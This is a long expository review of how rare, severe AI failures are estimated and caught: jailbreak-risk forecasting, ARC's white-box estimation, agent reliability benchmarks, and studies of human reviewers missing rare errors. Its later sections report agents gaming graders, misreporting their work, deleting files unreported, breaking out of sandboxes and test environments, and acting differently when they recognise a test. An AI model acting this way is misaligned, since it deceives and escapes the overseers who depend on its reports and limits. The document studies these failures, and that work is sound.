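Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models, using queries that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst query, including those with other sample sizes, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts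 must have been far off. Most of those large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was always below 0.02.

The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a rival method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest. A developer who relied on the first method would still be falsely reassured about one time in three. Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk over all queries, and found that it can be high even when no single query is very likely to succeed.

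The researchers assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Their largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. They expect the trend to hold for billions of queries, but checking this would have cost too much. Going from a million tests to ten billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000.

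### Failures of a kind that the tests lack

A straight line through the highest test scores is useful only if the worst queries after release resemble the worst ones in the tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. If those prompts differ in kind from the rest, perhaps because they rely on a trick that no ordinary user would think of, the test scores carry almost no information about them.

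Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error by source. Noise from having only a few high scores makes the forecast slightly too high on average. If the true tail is curved instead of straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the tests lack a rare kind of input, the forecast is always too low. A better forecasting formula can't fix that last error, because the information needed isn't in the test data.

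The researchers looked for the problem in real conversations, using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. They based the risk score on the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one example, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk score among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large as the first. An offensive first word is a mild failure, and all the prompts came from one collection. Still, these consistent underestimates are a serious warning against using such a forecast alone to justify a release.

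Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group that represents the tests and a large group that represents use after release. They use the small group to forecast the worst scores in the large one, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it, so that the model's failures lie closer to the forecast line.

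A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one early version, where the model had to keep a password secret, training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

With that protection, training on the password game reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods made the worst leaks far less likely. In a simple game where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps, the new method did no better than ordinary training at first (factors of 14 and 15), but about twice as well once each forecast also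 had a correction learned from the training data. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' answers, but a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

The models trained so far have had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. A larger limitation is that the training needs examples of the rare inputs. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum generated the unusual attacks themselves and made them 0.32 percent of each set, so that a small group usually had none and a large group usually had some. A developer can do the same for kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, but the method protects much less against kinds that nobody has collected examples of.

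### Estimating risk from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network itself, without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if twenty internal features are all active at once, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one cause activates all twenty features together, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

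A more general version of the idea tracks probabilities through the network. It starts with a description of the likely inputs, estimates the range of values this produces in the first layer, uses that estimate for the second layer, and continues to the output. ARC considers the simple form of this method fundamentally flawed because each step discards information about how the previous layer computed its values. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer, compute it again in the next layer, and check that the two answers match. They always match, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50 percent chance of a match.

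Accurately estimating catastrophic failure rates for every possible network is almost certainly infeasible, because the general problem is at least as hard as some that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. ARC hopes rough estimates will be enough for the case it fears most, a model that behaves well in training while intending harm. Such a model would cause catastrophes far more often than a harmless one does by accident, so researchers could distinguish the two even if an estimate were off by a large factor.

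When ARC first set out this approach, its methods had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success since then. It studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights, as they have before training. One test was to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold. The new method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, a hundred times rarer.

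The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. In estimates of average outputs that used the same amount of computation, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. To speed up progress, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) started a public contest with a planned prize pool of at least $100,000. ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that even the first step, handling random networks, was incomplete. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase used random networks with 16 layers and closed on 17 October 2026.

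Training makes the problem much harder because it creates the kind of structure that the method assumes is absent. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes some progress on trained two-layer networks. For larger networks, ARC hopes to watch the training process and record each new piece of structure as it forms, but one of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. He adds that ARC has spent very little time on how to describe real users' inputs or define good behaviour mathematically.

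## Do more accurate AI agents also fail less severely?

Developers can seldom measure the worst failures before release, but those failures might become rarer or milder as models get more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues looked for this in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found mistakes in the other 24.

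Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time. They scored the agents on four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | What it measures | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Little improvement |
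| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Modest gains on rewording; most models already coped with the rest |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better on the whole, with one important exception |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Clearly fewer violations |

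The overall reliability score, which averages the first three, rose only slightly in 24 months, although the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The safety results are more encouraging. On τ-bench, the newest models were much less likely to change a booking without authority, skip an identity check or give in to a customer who was trying to get around the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. There is good evidence that newer agents break rules less often, but much less evidence that their remaining violations are milder, because most violations were of low or moderate severity in old and new models alike.

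If the mix of severities stays the same, halving the number of violations still halves the expected loss. That may be far too little for a use with little tail tolerance. At half its present rate, system B from the earlier example would still make a $10 million error every two days, but its owner can tolerate only one every 200 days.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score as

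safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Suppose two agents both score 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions. One never breaks a rule, so its safety score is 1. The other does the worst kind of harm on 1 percent of tasks, so its safety score is 0.99. If safety counted equally as a fourth dimension, their overall scores would be 0.85 and 0.8475, a difference few buyers would notice. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate, hard constraint, so that good results on the other dimensions cannot make up for a decline in safety.

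The safety score is itself an average, though. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4 percent of tasks also scores 0.99, because each low-severity violation counts as 0.25. A buyer who cares about rare, severe failures needs the number of violations at each severity level, which the study gives for τ-bench.

### Failing at random or on the same tasks

Two agents that each succeed on 90 percent of attempts can differ in how often they succeed on all five runs of a task. If the first fails at random, with a 1-in-10 chance on any attempt at any task, it succeeds on all five runs 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If the second always fails the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds at the others, it succeeds on all five runs for 90 percent of tasks.

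To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of a task's runs that succeed, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs the first agent would score 0.64 and the second 1. (With only five runs, chance raises the first agent's expected score to about 0.71, so a small test makes erratic agents look somewhat steadier than they are.)

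The second agent is easier to deploy safely if its future tasks resemble the ones in the test. Testers who try each task once will find every task it fails, and the owner can then avoid giving it those tasks. With the first agent, testers who try a task five times will still miss the problem 59 percent of the time.

However, random failures are easier to fix by repetition. If the first agent does each task five times and uses the majority answer, it gets about 99 percent right. The second stays at 90 percent because its failures are common-cause failures, which affect every run alike. Voting works only if someone can compare the results before they take effect. A company can have an agent draft a refund five times and pay the majority version, but voting doesn't help if the agent pays the refund on every run.

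Real agents were quite inconsistent. All 15 models often failed at tasks that they solved on other attempts, and they tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. The order can determine how bad an error is. For example, if an agent deletes a database before copying it, there is nothing left to copy, whereas copying it first lets someone check the copy before the original is deleted.

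Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task. They accept that variation is welcome in some work, such as brainstorming, and let users leave consistency out of the scores.

### Knowing when to hand a case over

An agent that fails fairly often can still be safe to use if it recognises the cases it is likely to get wrong and hands them to a person. This requires good calibration, meaning that the agent succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks for which it states 80 percent confidence. It also requires good discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about the ones it gets wrong.

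An agent can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If it is right on 90 percent of tasks and states 90 percent confidence on every one, its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't help users identify the 10 percent it gets wrong.

Say a company gives 1,000 tasks to an agent with 90 percent accuracy and wants no more than 10 errors to get through. With perfect discrimination, people need to review only the 90 cases the agent is least certain about. With no discrimination, they have to review 900 cases picked at random to find 90 of the 100 errors. So one agent could need human review of 9 percent of its work and another, equally accurate agent 90 percent. These figures optimistically assume that reviewers catch every error they see.

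Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, and Anthropic's Claude models did especially well. Discrimination, which matters more for deciding which cases to hand over, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the most recent models.

Confidence is also not enough when errors differ greatly in cost. A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of the check. If a check costs $20, an error costing $5 is never worth looking for, but a possible $10 million error justifies a check whenever its chance is above 1 in 500,000. A few hundred test runs can't confirm that an agent's confidence is accurate to that level. The sensible rule is for the agent to hand over every action that could cause such a costly error, however confident it is. This may be affordable, since Anthropic estimated that fewer than 1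 percent of agents' actions are irreversible.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence only after they had finished, when a wrong refund would already have gone out. An agent's account of its own work may also be false. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

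Agents also often overlook signs of trouble. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors occurred within roughly the first fifth of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's earlier state alone would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs.

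Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent probably wouldn't have handed the case over, because it didn't recognise that anything was wrong.

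### Cheating and leaving the sandbox

An agent can also get a good accuracy score by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that grades it. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

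| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the differences between developers are probably too large to be explained by capability alone. Training choices probably matter a great deal. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers for the hardest technical problems, cheated exactly as often as Opus 5.5.

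These rates count every cheating run equally, regardless of how much harm it did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A model that rarely cheats, but does so in this way, could do more harm than one that often inflates its own test scores.

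Cheating can do serious damage even when the task itself is low-stakes. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat on such tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. The true rate may also be higher than the measured one, because AISI used an AI monitor that can miss some cases.

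Anthropic tested its own models for similar misbehaviour by deliberately weakening a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and counting how often each model used files or login details from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did this in 39 percent of scenarios, the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent.

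That is a twelvefold improvement between versions of one model, which shows that a more capable model can behave much better. But for a use that could tolerate one such breach in a million tasks, a rate of 3.1 percent would be 31,000 times too high. The comparison is harsh because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a normal one would offer fewer opportunities for a breach.

Some of the improvement might also come from the model recognising when it is being tested. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) discusses a separate set of Anthropic's audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Mythos 5.2 showed strong signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema notes that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave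 better or worse.

As its models improved, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It made the change in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### How much the tests can detect

Rabanser and colleagues' detailed figures on rule-breaking come from 26 customer-service tasks, each run five times, for a total of 130 runs. By the rule of three, an agent that broke no rules in those runs could still break one on up to 2.3 percent of tasks. If the five runs of a task tend to turn out alike, they provide little more information than a single run, and the bound is closer to 11 percent. The test is far too small to measure failures that happen once in a billion tasks. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and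 Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the leading models on Gray Swan's tracker.

An AI model judged which runs contained violations and how severe they were, and the researchers left human checks to future work. Even a fairly accurate judge can give misleading results when violations are rare. Suppose it wrongly reports a severe violation in 1 percent of harmless runs, and real ones happen once in 10,000 runs. About 99 of every 100 reports would then be false.

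Users' reports give a rough idea of how severe failures are in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor, 17 percent significant and 3.4 percent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are presumably more likely to write about bad incidents. The number of tasks that went well is also unknown, so the 3.4 percent can't be converted into a rate of severe failures per task.

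### Would enough capability make reliability work redundant?

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, and an agent that does well on a benchmark may do much worse after a small change in its inputs. Rabanser and colleagues agree that perfect accuracy would eliminate severe failures, but they call the argument for simply raising accuracy "practically vacuous". Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

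The study does give the objection some support. Safety and calibration generally improved with model size, and newer models broke fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, but they cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. If they are right, at least some of the improvement came from work that is redundant according to the objection.

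## Do human reviewers catch rare AI errors?

Companies that don't trust an AI system to act alone usually have a person approve its output. How much this helps depends on how many severe errors the person notices. If the system makes a severe error with probability p, and the reviewer misses a share m of those errors, they get through at a rate of

p × m.

A reviewer who misses two thirds of severe errors lowers their rate from one in 10,000 to one in 15,000. To lower it tenfold, to one in 100,000, the reviewer would have to catch 90 percent. System B from the earlier example makes its $10 million error once in a million tasks, and its owner can tolerate one in 200 million, so B's reviewers would have to catch 99.5 percent. They would also have to read a million tasks a day. At a minute each, that is full-time work for about 2,100 people.

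The Health and Safety Executive estimates that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly 1 time in 10. A reviewer with that failure rate would be just good enough to make uncaught AI errors ten times rarer. In experiments, people checking AI output have usually done much worse.

### Why people miss rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists were searching for rare targets long before people began checking AI. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of trials did. Later studies found the effect in searches for letters,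 weapons, road hazards and tumours, and among medical professionals at work.

People can miss a target because they have trouble telling it apart from everything else, or because they demand a lot of evidence before reporting one. Psychologists measure the first as sensitivity and the second as the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, sensitivity did not change consistently, but people's criterion became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices.

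A stricter criterion for flagging targets makes sense for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose 10,000 images include 100 targets, and a reviewer misses 7 of them and raises 990 false alarms. If the reviewer adopts a criterion strict enough to raise the misses to 30, and sensitivity stays the same, the standard model predicts about 130 false alarms. Accuracy rises from 90 to 98 percent, although the reviewer misses more than four times as many targets. The stricter criterion is better only if a miss does less than about 37 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a severe AI error may do millions of times as much harm.

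The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that striking results were easier to publish. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Mind wandering may be another, simpler reason that people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10 percent of the screens for some people and on 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, the rarity of targets did little to help predict misses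 once mind wandering was taken into account.

The result surprised Dewis and colleagues. They conclude only that mind wandering explains much of the effect and that rarity probably has some direct influence too. They couldn't control whose mind wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, might have caused both the wandering and the misses. If they are right, shorter shifts might help reviewers more than instructions to be suspicious would.

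### Experiments on checking AI

People who check AI output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In four experiments, people received output that they believed came from an AI system, and some of it was wrong.

| Reviewers | What they checked | Items with errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | Suggested ratings of mammograms | 12 of 40 | When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 46 percent, depending on experience |
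| 44 physicians trained in using AI | Suggested diagnoses for fictitious patients | 3 of 6, for half of the physicians | Average scores of 73.3 percent with the errors and 84.9 percent without |
| 20 primary care physicians | Draft replies to patients' messages | 4 of 18 | Physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average |
| 36 programmers | Python code from an AI agent | 2 of 6 with a hidden defect, 2 of 6 with an obvious one | Programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects |

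The mammogram experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, is the oldest of the four. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on physicians' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) explains that the researchers made up the supposed AI suggestions themselves and kept the first ten correct so that the radiologists would come to trust them. Very experienced radiologists resisted the later wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

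Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of a set of scans as normal without AI, but only 23 percent when an AI system wrongly marked aneurysms on them. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as normal either way. Each group's figures come from only 30 readings, so the disagreement with Dratsch's result may be due to chance. A marked spot may also be easier to dismiss than a suggested rating of a whole mammogram.

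Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. After statistical adjustment, the physicians who received some wrong suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

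The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages, including four with errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90 percent called the drafts trustworthy, and 75 percent called them safe to use.

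The programming experiment gives the most detail about how checking fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each programmer six short tasks and an AI agent to write the code. Programmers could submit their work only after it passed automatic checks, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The hidden defects in the code passed these checks. Programmers failed to fix 43 of the defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

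In 65 of the 71 cases the programmer went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should then be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases the programmers produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without realising what it meant.

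Good checking took time and skill. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success also depended on how hard the defect was to find, ranging from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The average of 39 percent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

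An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it raises the possibility that reviewers sometimes do worse with an AI assistant than without one.

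Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Reviewers might be no more careful with advice from a trusted colleague.

### From one error in three to one in 10,000

None of these experiments tested whether people catch rare errors, because between a fifth and a half of the items contained an error that the reviewers had to find for themselves. A system that makes a severe error once in 10,000 tasks has an error rate at least 2,000 times lower.

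Testing reviewers directly at that error rate would be slow. A reviewer who checks 40 documents a day would see one such error a year. To observe how reviewers respond to 30 such errors, researchers would need 300,000 documents, or a year's work from 30 people.

The research on prevalence suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of errors at a rate of one in 10,000 than participants missed in these experiments, but this inference goes far beyond the data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had a target on 2 to 5 percent of trials, and none went below 1 percent. Participants also searched for objects in pictures, which is different from judging whether a diagnosis or a piece of code is right.

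Feedback complicates the inference further. The shift in people's criterion was larger when they were told after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because almost all of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. People who approve AI output seldom get such feedback. Without it, the low-prevalence effect has disappeared in some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, and reversed in some classification tasks, where people broaden their definition of a target as real targets become rarer.

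A severe error may also be easier to notice than the subtle defects in the experiments. Most clerks would presumably question a $10 million invoice for office chairs. Higher stakes may also make people more careful. Kunar and colleagues found that volunteers missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task.

On the other hand, a reviewer who has seen only correct output for a year has far more reason to trust the system than Dratsch's radiologists had after ten mammograms. Dissanayake and colleagues found hints that trust can return quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers call this suggestive because the second group had only six people. But at an error rate of one in 10,000, nearly every task follows a long run of correct ones.

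A company that hasn't measured its own reviewers should probably assume they will do no better than the people in these experiments. Even if they caught 39 percent of severe errors, as the programmers did, a rate of one in 10,000 would fall only to about one in 16,000.

### Where review works

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening, where cancers are rare. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading work by 44 percent. Both methods cleared healthy women equally often. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

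In MASAI, AI-supported screening also missed fewer invasive cancers than standard screening (75 compared with 89) and fewer cancers that had grown beyond the smallest size category (38 compared with 48). These comparisons are only descriptive, but they are somewhat encouraging. Severity matters when assessing rare catastrophic errors because a system could find more cancers overall and still miss more of the dangerous ones.

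Even so, AI-supported screening caught 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent in the standard group and the 90 percent needed for a tenfold reduction. The radiologists were also looking for cancers, not AI mistakes. MASAI's good overall result is compatible with the eye-tracking study because an AI system can help people find more cancers than it leads them to overlook.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps with mammograms because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the programming results, where finding a defect usually required working out what could go wrong. It also fits *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in clinics, which reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes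 from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A clinician who was in the room can easily spot a wrong word, but omissions are harder because the clinician has to notice something that isn't on the page. Errors were very common in those notes, so the result doesn't show that clinicians would catch a one-in-10,000 error.

### Second readers, planted errors and warnings

The obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer, but this helps less if both reviewers miss errors for the same reasons. If each reviewer independently misses 30 percent of errors, 9 percent of errors get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses instead have a common cause, the formula for two safety channels gives about 17 percent.

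Researchers disagree about how much a second reader helps with rare targets. Kunar and colleagues list double reading among the methods that reduce the low-prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, call it a particularly poor remedy because two searchers tend to miss the same targets. Both appear to rely on the same experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, although Kunar's group also has a later study.

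Another approach is to plant known errors among the real work so that reviewers expect to find something. Many countries already require this at airports, where X-ray machines project fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags and the screener then learns that the threat was fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) on 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. Of the 250 real screens, 25 contained a T. The researchers either scattered 50 extra screens among these, all with a T, or inserted a block of 50 extra screens, half with a T. Both versions helped the students find more of the Ts in the real screens, and false alarms stayed rare.

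Planted targets helped only if they resembled the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, their improvement on each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from Wolfe's group, where showing a water bottle on 44 percent of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1 percent. Like tests before release, planted errors protect mainly against failures that somebody has already thought of. If a company plants wrong dates in AI-drafted contracts, its reviewers may become very good at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing a missing clause.

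Chen and Howe found no convincing advantage of planting targets over double reading. They compared having two people read every image with having one person read each image and using the time saved for planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. With shapes that resembled tumours, planting led to more hits but also more false alarms, and sensitivity (the ability to tell images with a target from those without) was about the same. They therefore recommended against a clinical trial of planting.

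Their conclusion is reasonable for breast screening, where a false alarm means more tests and worry for a healthy woman. But it depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If a false alarm takes up five minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $10 million, catching more errors is well worth the extra false alarms, even if reviewers get no better at telling errors from correct output.

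Planted errors also let a company measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. If it plants about 30 errors and the reviewers catch them all, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 90 percent. For system B's 99.5 percent, the company needs to plant 600 errors, and reviewers must again catch them all. The company then has to keep planting errors, because reviewers who stop finding any may pay less attention.

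Many other remedies have failed. People still missed rare targets when researchers made them wait before answering, split the image into two parts, or used an eye tracker to show them where they hadn't looked. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers searching for letters but not those searching for cancers. Kunar and colleagues got people to miss fewer cancers by falsely telling them that they were missing about twice as many as most people. But false alarms also rose, and an employer would struggle to keep up the deception for long.

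Warnings about particular cases are more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating that three models from other families gave the suggestion. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

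The traffic light directs a physician's limited attention to the cases that need it. But if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light turns green on a wrong diagnosis, and the physician may trust that diagnosis more. Half of the cases in the trial contained errors, so it couldn't show how often this would happen when errors are rare.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Asking reviewers to decide first would probably make them more independent, but it would lose much of the time the company used AI to save.

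### Should AI replace human code review?

Many software teams require one programmer to approve another's changes before they take effect. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should take over most of this work, starting from doubts about how well human review ever worked. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their time reviewing code, authors often wait more than a day for comments, and a study at Microsoft concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind.

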